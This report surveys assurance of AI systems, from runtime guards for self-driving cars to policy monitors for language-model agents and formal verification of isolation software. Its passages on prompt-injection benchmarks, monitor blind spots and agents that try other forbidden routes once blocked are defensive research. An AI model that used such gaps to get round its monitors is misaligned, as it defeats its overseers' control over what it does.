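In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that developers should minimise the trust they place in AI components. Conventional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for AI that learns from data. They therefore want safety to depend on simpler components that engineers do understand. They also see merit in the alternative, which is to gather enough evidence about the AI itself to trust it, and expect most systems to combine the two approaches.

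The case for runtime assurance is strongest when a guard can detect danger without AI. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone is leaving its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible. For instance, a shuttle bus with its own track needs much simpler perception than one that shares the road.

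In ordinary traffic, a guard may need a neural network to perceive the road. A guard that checks the car's plans against the driving system's own model of the road will miss whatever that model leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle, and never determined where she was going. Even a flawless guard would have lacked that information if it relied on the same software.

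A guard with its own radar and conventional software avoids this problem but detects fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions. A guard has to detect an emergency and choose the right response, though it arguably doesn't need to understand how the emergency arose, because in the last second a car can only brake or swerve.

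Some tasks also have no safe state to fall back on. Stopping may be safe on an empty street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. Even a nuclear reactor, the classic example of a machine with a shutdown system, may need expert operators to complete the shutdown. If no backup can keep the system safe, the recoverable set is empty and the Simplex proof has no state to start from.

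Another objection is that the guard and the system it guards may fail together. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 emergencies. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million. But suppose both fail only in low sun, which is present in 1% of emergencies, and each then fails once in 100. Even if their failures in low sun are independent of each other, both fail together once in a million emergencies. If both fail on exactly the same images, the guard adds no protection.

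Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They recommend diversity, meaning components with different designs and training data, but say there is no feasible way to show that such components fail independently. Sha's 2001 paper reached a related conclusion about ordinary software. According to Foo's summary in the slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core.

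They therefore use diversity as one layer of defence in depth. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as a last resort. The limitation system makes costly shutdowns rarer, so it is useful even though the final guarantee doesn't depend on it. A self-driving car could have similar layers. Suppose the driving system mistakes an obstruction for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A separate AI safety system might recognise the obstruction and change lanes early, so that the conventional emergency brake doesn't have to act.

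Another proposal is to divide driving into narrow operating conditions, each with its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, a camera with conventional software could look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions reliably, a task that the proposal's proponents think may be simple enough to assure.

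The table gives their assessment of the main designs.

| Design | Assessment |
|---|---|
| AI perceives and acts without a guard | Not assured |
| A guard checks actions using the AI's own picture of the world | Not assured |
| Diverse AI systems build one shared picture, and a guard checks actions against it | Weakly assured |
| A conventional guard uses its own sensors | Assured, but may intervene crudely or too often |
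| The previous two designs together | Assured, with fewer crude interventions |
| The combined design with a conventional guard for each operating condition | Assured, with more suitable interventions |

These replies address crude interventions better than missed hazards. Extra layers of AI can make emergency braking rarer, but if the conventional guard can't detect a cyclist approaching from the side, only the weakly assured layers protect the cyclist. "Assured" in the lower rows therefore applies only to hazards that the conventional guard can detect and avoid.

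The difficulty is smaller when a conventional program can inspect the AI's work directly, as in the sorting example. Bloomfield and Rushby note that analysis tools or simulators can often check a plan, a schedule or a piece of code, however the AI produced it. This kind of guard doesn't need a camera, but someone still has to specify what counts as acceptable.

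## Does rule enforcement at run time work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, and an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result. Because tool calls have a fixed format, an ordinary program can also inspect them. In runtime enforcement, a monitor outside the model checks each proposed call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or makes the model generate another.

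Enforcing rules on an agent's actions at run time avoids much of the difficulty of verifying the language model itself. The guardrails in Vassilev's argument must handle every way of wording a request, but a rule such as "never refund more than €500" applies to one number in one kind of call. If every refund passes through the monitor, the rule holds regardless of the prompt.

### One rule and four events

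Many policies depend on what happened earlier. An example is "send a file outside the company only if someone approved that file earlier". To write it as a formula, engineers need a temporal operator that refers to the past, O φ ("once"), which means that φ held at some earlier moment:

for every file f, G [send outside(f) ⇒ O approved(f)]

The table shows a monitor checking this rule over four events.

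| | Event | Files approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager approves the budget | Budget | Recorded |
| 2 | The agent reads the salary list | Budget | Allowed |
| 3 | The agent tries to send the budget to an outside auditor | Budget | Allowed |
| 4 | The agent tries to send the salary list to the same auditor | Budget | Blocked |

The monitor only has to keep a list of approved files and look up each file before the agent sends it. Events 3 and 4 use the same tool and the same recipient, so a rule that simply allows or forbids sending files outside would allow both or block both. The formula has to refer to the specific file f. If it required only that some file was approved earlier, it would allow event 4 because the manager approved the budget. The engineer also has to decide how long an approval lasts. Replacing O with O[0, 24 hours] would make approvals expire after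 a day.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes an attempt from its effect. If the monitor counts the blocked call, event 4, as a permanent violation and blocks everything after a violation, the agent can do no more work, even if the manager approves the salary list five minutes later. A monitor meant to let work continue should compare each new call with the actions that took place, and keep the blocked attempt only for the audit log.

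Ferrando proves that a monitor of this kind prevents every violation if four conditions hold:

- Every action passes through the monitor.
- Nothing else happens between the check and the action.
- The monitor rejects every call that would break the rule.
- If the monitor rejects a call or fails, the call does not run.

The proof resembles the one for the braking car's guard. The history obeys the rule at the start, and each call the monitor releases keeps it that way. But the first condition depends on the software that isolates the agent from everything else, and that software would need its own proof.

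### Blocking a call and stopping a car

In one respect an agent is easier to guard than a car, because a monitor can block an email just before it goes out. However, an agent usually lacks the physical model, recoverable set and backup controller on which the Simplex design relies. No equation predicts how customers, colleagues and databases will respond to an agent, so engineers usually can't calculate which situations it can still recover from. For example, an airline's agent might cancel a customer's flight, as the policy allows, and then find that the policy forbids the only replacement. Blocking the new booking would obey the rule but strand the customer. The agent can stop, report an error or hand over to a person, but whether any of these is safe depends on what it has already done.

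### Four designs

Each rule in AgentSpec, published in 2025, has a trigger, a condition and a response. When the agent proposes a call that matches the trigger, AgentSpec checks the condition and, if it is met, can block the call.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. It works as follows:

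1. The model generates a tool call, for example to look up an order.
2. Agent-C fetches the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. The solver checks whether the history, including the new call, could still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If so, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

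With an open-weight model, Agent-C can use a form of constrained generation, returning to the start of the rejected call and continuing from there. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning.

The solver's search for an acceptable continuation is the closest these systems come to a recoverable set, but it covers only the rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the search treats closing as certain to work, though the tool may fail. Agent-C's proof covers only runs that end normally, but a run can also end in an error before the agent has met such a requirement.

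VIGIL, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), enforces the rules in the documentation of "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that agents obtain from third parties. In one recorded run, an agent looking for moving objects in dashcam video estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate in the next step without first validating it, although the policy required this. Every call looked normal, and the final output passed its format check. VIGIL combines the run's history and the rule into one query for a solver. If they contradict each other, the solver identifies the facts responsible, and VIGIL blocks the call.

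Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, lets several kinds of monitor supervise the same agent. In one of his examples, an agent repairs computer systems. A temporal monitor checks that an approval and a recent backup precede each repair, while an ordinary program inspects the destination and content of the agent's reports. AgenticRV combines their verdicts before an action goes ahead.

| System | Rules | Point of intervention | Method of checking |
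|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Trigger, condition and response | Before a matching call runs | Evaluates the condition |
| Agent-C | Order of calls, their arguments and data held by the tools | While the model generates a call, or just after | Solver looks for a compliant continuation |
| VIGIL | Order of calls, their arguments and the flow of data between them | Before each call runs | One solver query per decision |
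| AgenticRV | Whatever each monitor's language can express | At any point where the software can hold an action back | Each monitor's own method, then a combined decision |

### What the tests measured

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, eliminated hazardous actions by agents that act in physical settings, and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. AgentSpec did less well when Kamath and colleagues compared it with Agent-C, where 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks stayed within the policy. A rival team wrote the AgentSpec rules for that comparison, so its developers might have done better. But Kamath and colleagues also say that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to data held by the tools, such as who owns an order.

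The claim for Agent-C is stronger, at 100% conformance and 0% harm. The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The team added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and translated the policies into Agent-C's language by hand. Another language model simulated the customer. The table gives results for three of the five models, and Agent-C's conformance and harm figures are the same in every row. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

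| Model and tasks | Conformance, unguarded | Utility, unguarded | Utility, Agent-C | Harm in adversarial tasks, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% |
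| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% |

Agent-C blocks every call that would break its rules, so a correct implementation should score 100% on conformance if the rules match the policy. Full conformance also guarantees zero harm by definition, because Kamath and colleagues count a task as harmful only if the agent both broke the policy and achieved the malicious goal. The harm figure is therefore not a separate finding. The results are good evidence that the enforcement works, but they don't measure harms that the policy doesn't forbid.

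The utility figures are more informative than the conformance figures, because a monitor could achieve perfect conformance by blocking everything. Agent-C raised utility for all five models on both sets of tasks. Part of the gain may come from how utility is defined, since an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. Even with Agent-C, the two commercial models failed more than half of the airline tasks.

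Enforcement also made tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 unguarded. Memory use rose by only about 3%. For the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, having to prompt again from the beginning reduced retail utility to 36.5%, compared with 42.1% with constrained generation, and increased the number of tokens generated by about two-thirds.

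Li and colleagues tested VIGIL mainly as a detector. On 152 labelled agent runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. They also confirmed violations in 34 of 216 runs with skills from NVIDIA, Databricks and other suppliers. One resulted from a defect in how NVIDIA's skills fitted together, which the maintainer acknowledged. These figures show that agents break documented rules in ordinary work, but they don't measure how often an agent would finish its task after VIGIL blocked a call.

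In a controlled experiment for AgenticRV, Ferrando found that the chosen requirements needed both a temporal monitor and a separate program that checked reports. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for combining methods. Its monitor checks where things are, the order of events and the content of texts. For example, a protected aircraft in a simulated medical evacuation may not carry ammunition, even if only the free text of its cargo list mentions it. The three checks together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, but any one or two of them let a substantial share succeed. After a refusal, four out of five episodes still reached an outcome that complied with the rules. No one has yet put these agents into service, so the figures describe only the simulations.

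### A monitor needs a good record

Some of the same researchers studied how much temporal rules would have achieved against attacks that others had already recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' tool calls through MonPoly, an existing monitor, without running any agent again. The records came mainly from two security benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in material such as emails can misdirect an agent. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final step.

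The study used five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, paying money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

| Records | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

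These rates would be poor for automatic blocking. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of normal runs, because a banking agent's normal work includes paying bills. The alarms also often came late or not at all. In just over half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In 18%, a rule fired only at that call, and in 30%, no rule fired.

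Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the records, not the logic. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the condition "someone approved this earlier" is never true, and each rule flags every action of its type. A keyword list would have flagged the same actions. Similarly, if the log left out event 1 in the file example, the monitor would block the budget as well as the salary list. Rules distinguished attacks from normal work better when the records included relevant details, such as where the agent had found a payee. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express, and they propose twelve fields for future records.

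The record also has to be trustworthy. Ferrando notes that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did. For the file rule, the approval should come directly from the system where the manager gave it.

### Obeying the rules and being safe in effect

In a replay, the agent can't react to being blocked. Dantas and colleagues argue that this reaction matters a great deal. They distinguish safety per action, which is the share of unsafe actions that the monitor blocks, from safety over a whole task. They measure safety over a whole task by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the safety property.

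In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions by two open-weight models on τ-bench, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. After the monitor blocked an action, the agents tended to try other forbidden routes instead of a permitted one, and many tasks stalled. Even with a high blocking rate, some violations can get through. An agent that attempts 50 forbidden calls and has 47 blocked still carries out three.

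The 5% figure counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. An abandoned task counts as a failure even if the agent broke no rule, so the other 95% did not necessarily end in harm. A monitor that blocked everything would score zero even though it was perfectly safe. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from one study in one narrow domain.

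The tests of Agent-C give another reason for caution. They used the same benchmark and a utility measure almost the same as the safe success rate, but the three open-weight models completed 35% to 53% of tasks within the policy with Agent-C, and 27% to 39% with AgentSpec, which only blocked calls. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and may have encoded the policies differently. It still suggests that enforcement does not inevitably lead to a rate below 5%, and that giving the agent a permitted alternative helps. Dantas and colleagues recommend going further, with rules that cover whole plans and software that finds a safe new plan after a violation.

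They also warn that even a monitor that never misses a violation will report no problem while the agent does harm if the formula doesn't express what people wanted. With the looser version of the file rule, the salary list would reach the auditor and the log would show full compliance.

### Rules written by a language model

Few people can write temporal formulas, so developers increasingly ask language models to translate policies from ordinary language into formulas. The survey by Dantas and colleagues cites Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and planning problems differ from security policies, so today's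 models may do much better on rules for agents. The gap between GPT-4o's two scores matters more than the scores themselves, because software can easily check a formula's grammar but not whether it means what its author intended.

In a more encouraging trial by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Agent-C rules for the retail policy, and Qwen3-8B then achieved 100% conformance and 42.1% utility, the same as with the handwritten rules. The machine-written rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include unnecessary checks. The trial covered one policy and only ordinary tasks, so it probably would not have revealed a missing rule that matters only when a customer is trying to cheat.

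Planetarium can measure accuracy because it has a correct formal version of each problem to compare with the translation. A company translating its own policy has no such version. SkillSentry (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic checks that don't need one. GPT-5.4 reads a skill's documentation and writes step-by-step guidance, and a program then checks it for errors such as two steps with the same name or a step that depends on itself. A rule that is well formed but wrong would pass these checks. The guidance is meant to make agents more reliable, not safer, and it raised their task success by an average of 24.1% over 15 skills.

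*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a paper on combining language models with runtime monitoring, argues that models may propose specifications but a formal method must turn them into monitors. It also warns against accepting machine-written specifications at face value, and lists the need for human vetting as a limitation of existing translation methods.

People make mistakes too. In the offline study, Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to decide which tools counted as approvals or payments. They found that the keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Both errors were in the program that translated tool calls into the formulas' terms; the formulas were correct. A reviewer therefore has to check the translation as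 well as the formulas. One way is to run both on short histories, such as the four events above, and ask the person responsible for the policy whether each verdict is right.

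## Can the software around an AI model be proved correct?

Ferrando's proof that a monitor prevents every violation assumes that the agent cannot act without going through the monitor. The braking car's guard needs a similar assumption, because a driving network that could overwrite the guard's memory could disable it. Operating systems, access controls and cryptography exist to make such assumptions true. They are ordinary programs, and engineers can state what they should do. Nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" or "harmless", but isolation between programs takes one line:

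for every program p and memory region m, G [p writes to m ⇒ p has permission to write to m]

Whether this holds depends on the operating system and the hardware, not on what p is for. The same proof would cover a calculator or a language model, so nobody would have to analyse the model's weights.

Containment of AI agents failed in several incidents in 2026, so proving the surrounding software correct has a practical use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, ranks permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from these priorities. AI also writes much of the surrounding code, and Cade Metz reports in *The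 New York Times* that start-ups and large AI laboratories are building systems to prove AI-written code correct.

*PerMIT* (2026) gives a proof about one part of an agent's surroundings, the memory it keeps between sessions, where an attacker might plant misleading text. One theorem states that two runs under different attacks produce the same actions, replies and protected memory as long as their transcripts match. This holds whatever strategy the agent follows, so the proof requires no knowledge of the language model. But the theorem is about a formal model of the memory system with a single user, and a checked proof cannot show that the deployed software matches that formal model. PerMIT's documentation lists ten modelling differences.

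### What proofs used to cost

The best-known verified isolation software is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs can communicate. In seL4, a program can use only the objects for which it holds a "capability", a token that grants specific rights. In the braking car, the camera network could hold capabilities for reading images and sending its estimate to the controller, but none for the controller's memory. Then even an attacker who took over the network could not rewrite the controller.

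Klein and colleagues described the original proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to the kernel. A team shared the work, so it took less than the 20 calendar years that some press accounts report. Testing had found 16 defects before verification, and verification found another 144.

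CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions. Its main theorem is that the translated program behaves as the original does. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Xavier Leroy reported that the work took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. About 14% of those lines were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages involved, and the other 76% were proof. Other accounts give a figure of six person-years, which refers to later, larger versions.

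At these prices, few developers could afford to verify anything, and every change to the code meant more work on the proof.

### What changed when AI began writing proofs

Most recent projects use Lean, a proof assistant similar to Rocq. It accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. An AI system can therefore make thousands of bad attempts, and Lean will not accept a false proof as long as its checker is sound. This suits language models, which produce text quickly but make mistakes.

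Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that use data unsafely. The work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days. It would have taken an estimated five or six months without AI, though nobody did the same work that way for comparison. Claude models did the routine cases and repairs, while new proof strategies still needed human insight.

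*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a more automatic process. People supply contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts, and a system called CryptoProver writes all the internal specifications and proofs. It finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99, without changing the code that runs. Those figures exclude the human work of preparing the contracts and facts.

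| Project | Size of the formal development | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 (2009) | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years, including tools |
| Move borrow checker (2026) | 39,000 lines | 27 working days |
| Signal's cryptographic library (2026) | About 6.5 million lines | Four calendar weeks for a team with AI agents |

Proofs now take less effort to write, but they are no shorter. *SafeJIT* (2026) verified a program that generates machine code while it runs. Its proofs for two types of processor come to about 485,000 lines for 6,500 lines of C, a ratio of 75 to 1. The proof grew fastest when the developers optimised the program for speed. Nobody is likely to read a proof of that length, so trust in it depends on the proof checker and on the much shorter statement of what it proves.

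### Signal's library, down to the machine instructions

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these projects, in which Google DeepMind verified libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol for encrypting messages. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the protocol. The team worked on the compiled machine code for Arm processors, not the source code.

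The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. In the handshake, called PQXDH, two people establish a shared secret. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the secret that the two people establish.
- Authentication: each person is communicating with the intended partner.
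- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a temporary break-in, the changing keys make later messages secret again.

Each property holds only under stated limits on what the attacker can do. For example, an attacker who keeps access to the phone can go on reading messages however often the keys change.

The developers first described in Lean how Arm instructions change memory and registers and how a Linux program runs. AI agents then helped people write the specifications, and teams of agents searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only after Lean had checked it against the approved specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides the result into just over 1.2 million lines for the protocol's specification and mathematics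 and 5.3 million showing that the instructions carry it out. The announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives a lower total of "over three million lines", so the count probably depends on what one includes.

Human reviewers concentrated on a small part of this material. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), experts reviewed every specification, and agents audited the finished work and marked 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, equal to 0.4% of the length of the proof. At an illustrative rate of 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need six or seven weeks to read those lines and more than 30 years to read all 6.5 million lines of the proof.

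The trusted lines contain substantial assumptions. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that contracts and assumptions replace the low-level cryptographic components in the proof. The proof therefore shows that libsignal combines these components securely if each meets its contract. It covers only a build for Arm processors under Linux, so it does not certify every Signal app or phone. Malicious code elsewhere in an app could also copy messages before encryption, and the proof would not reveal it.

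DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. To test the method, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the faulty versions could not be verified. ETV Bharat reports that the system produced a checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failed verification, since a prover can also fail on correct code. It shows that the specification was strict enough to exclude those two bugs, though not that it would exclude others.

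The four weeks may also understate the time needed to verify a similar library from scratch. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis and that Google did not disclose the cost. Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying protocol implementations in the machine code of two types of processor. DeepMind's claim to be first concerns only the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

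### Everything a proof has to trust

*CompCert4Lean* (2026), which used parallel coding agents to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, gives an unusually exact account of its trusted base, which includes:

1. The formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language. If the definition of C is wrong, the theorem concerns a different language.
2. The assumed behaviour of calls to outside software, such as the operating system.
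3. The unverified programs on either side of the compiler, from the preprocessor that prepares the source code to the linker that assembles the finished program.
4. Lean's core checker and the logical axioms it uses.
5. The software that turns the Lean version of CompCert into a running program, including Lean's own compiler, a C compiler and Lean's runtime.

Moving to a different proof assistant changed only the checker, the axioms and the software that runs the result. Errors in the definition of C or in the linker would do as much damage as before.

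Developers can shorten such a list in two ways. One is to check a program's output instead of trusting the program, as with the fast sorting program and its verified checker described earlier. CompCert4Lean does this with its register allocator, which decides where the compiled program keeps its values. Nobody proved the allocator correct, but a small verified program checks its answer each time.

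The other way is to prove the finished machine code, so that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. seL4's 2009 proof relied on the compiler, but its proofs now cover the binary. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) argues that this approach also works for any programming language, including handwritten machine code. It requires a detailed description of the processor, and often a separate proof for each type of processor. SafeJIT needed 221,000 lines for one processor and 264,000 for another.

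Smaller isolation software can also be verified, as researchers recently showed with the unmodified code of a monitor that keeps protected virtual machines apart on Arm processors. Most AI agents, however, run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The seL4 kernel could isolate an agent, but the agent's tools would then need drivers, file storage and network software, most of it unverified. The kernel's proof would guarantee that a fault in one of these parts can't spread to parts it has no permission to reach, but not that the parts themselves are correct.

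### How verified software has failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examines IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. It reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. For example, a crash while one system was saving a snapshot could lose data. Three bugs were in specifications, including one too weak to guarantee that a client's request takes effect exactly once. The other two were in the verification tools.

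Yang and colleagues had earlier tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. If two compilers produce programs that give different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers tested. In CompCert, the errors that produced wrong code came from parts without a proof, such as the front end that processed the source text. Another problem was in the description of a processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction with a number that did not fit, and the assembler rejected it. After the developers corrected these errors, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of computing time.

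| Failure | Part of the trusted base at fault |
|---|---|
| Eleven bugs in distributed systems, such as lost data after a crash | Unverified connecting code |
| Three bugs in distributed systems, such as requests that could take effect twice | Specification |
| Two bugs in the distributed systems' verification tools | Checker |
| Wrong code from CompCert's front end | Unverified code next to the proof |
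| Impossible instructions from CompCert | Model of the hardware |

Rounding errors that invalidate some proofs about neural networks also belong in the last row, because the verifiers assume exact arithmetic.

The proofs can still be useful despite these failures. Testers found no errors in the stages of CompCert that its proof covers, but they found many in the same stages of other compilers. The failures show that testers should look mostly at the boundary of the proof. Both studies found their bugs through ordinary testing and code review, so a proved system still needs testing and review.

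In verified cryptographic libraries, too, the proofs may cover only some of the code. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* points out that a library may replace proved code with special processor instructions for speed, and that the guarantees no longer apply directly to those instructions. CryptoProver's work, for example, covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that process several numbers at once, so a user who installs a "verified" library may be running an unverified version.

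### Who checks the specification?

People who wrote proofs by hand spent years working with a specification and often found its mistakes as they did so. An AI system can now write the code, the specification and the proof. If it misunderstands the task, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and Lean will still accept the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They spent most of their effort on specifications.

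Consider a program that compresses files, with this specification:

for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x

The formula is less complete than it looks. An AI system could satisfy it by storing every file unchanged. Even a program that does compress files could satisfy it and still crash on a damaged file sent by an attacker, because the formula covers only files that the program compressed itself.

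*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* acknowledges that if an agent writes specifications as well as proofs, a verifier's approval does not establish that the agent preserved the intended claim. CryptoProver therefore takes the outermost contracts and the trusted facts as fixed inputs. A mistaken internal specification may then make the proof fail, but it can't silently weaken the guarantee made to users.

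Cryptography has an advantage here because public standards already describe many algorithms in detail. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people translate a standard into Lean, sometimes with an agent's help. They check the translation by comparing it with the standard, testing it, and proving general properties it should have. Agents then write the proofs about the code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this approach for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys. Companies seldom have an equally precise description of the rules for their own AI agents.

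Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a more general discipline. Tan separates the soundness of a checker from the "fidelity" of a specification, meaning how well it captures the original requirement. A person's approval of a specification is then a recorded act, not a proof of fidelity. Tan divides a project into small units of work and keeps a record for each. For isolation in the braking car, the record might contain:

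- Requirement: the camera network must not interfere with the brake controller.
- Approved formalisation: the formula about writing to memory, with its version and the name of the engineer who approved it.
- Acceptance: Lean accepts a proof for the exact binary in the car.
- Fallback: if no proof passes, the car keeps its previous software.
- Evidence and readiness: what supports the checker's soundness and the formula's fidelity, and whether that evidence is complete.

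Writing the requirement beside the formula makes it easier to see where the two differ. For example, the network could use so much processor time that the controller brakes late, without ever writing to the controller's memory. The proof of the formula would still be valid, but the system would not meet the requirement. An engineer who noticed this would add a limit on processor time and approve a new version.

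Tan's framework also allows human judgement, statistical checks, conventional tools or no AI at all where a formal check is unsuitable. Tan tried it on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same values, so under the framework they went to engineers instead of being passed. The trial shows that someone can follow the procedure, but it was a single case run by Tan, did not involve software verification, and did not measure whether the records reduce mistakes.

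Records also need people who are responsible for them. Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless an organisation assigns responsibility. Agents also produce changes faster than existing review procedures can handle. Dykstra's six conditions include explicit assumptions, a responsible person, a visible list of what remains unknown, and upkeep as the system changes. For a proof, upkeep would mean withdrawing the claim when a new compiler, processor or permission falls outside the old assumptions.

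### Harm through permitted actions

Even a perfect specification of the surrounding software leaves out most of what an AI system might do wrong. Suppose a company runs an agent on a verified kernel, encrypts its messages with a verified library, and puts a policy monitor in front of its tools. The agent cannot read files it has no permission for, and nobody can intercept its messages. But the agent can still send a customer false advice in a correctly encrypted message. If it has permission to change the company's code, it can also add a harmful change without bypassing any of these protections.

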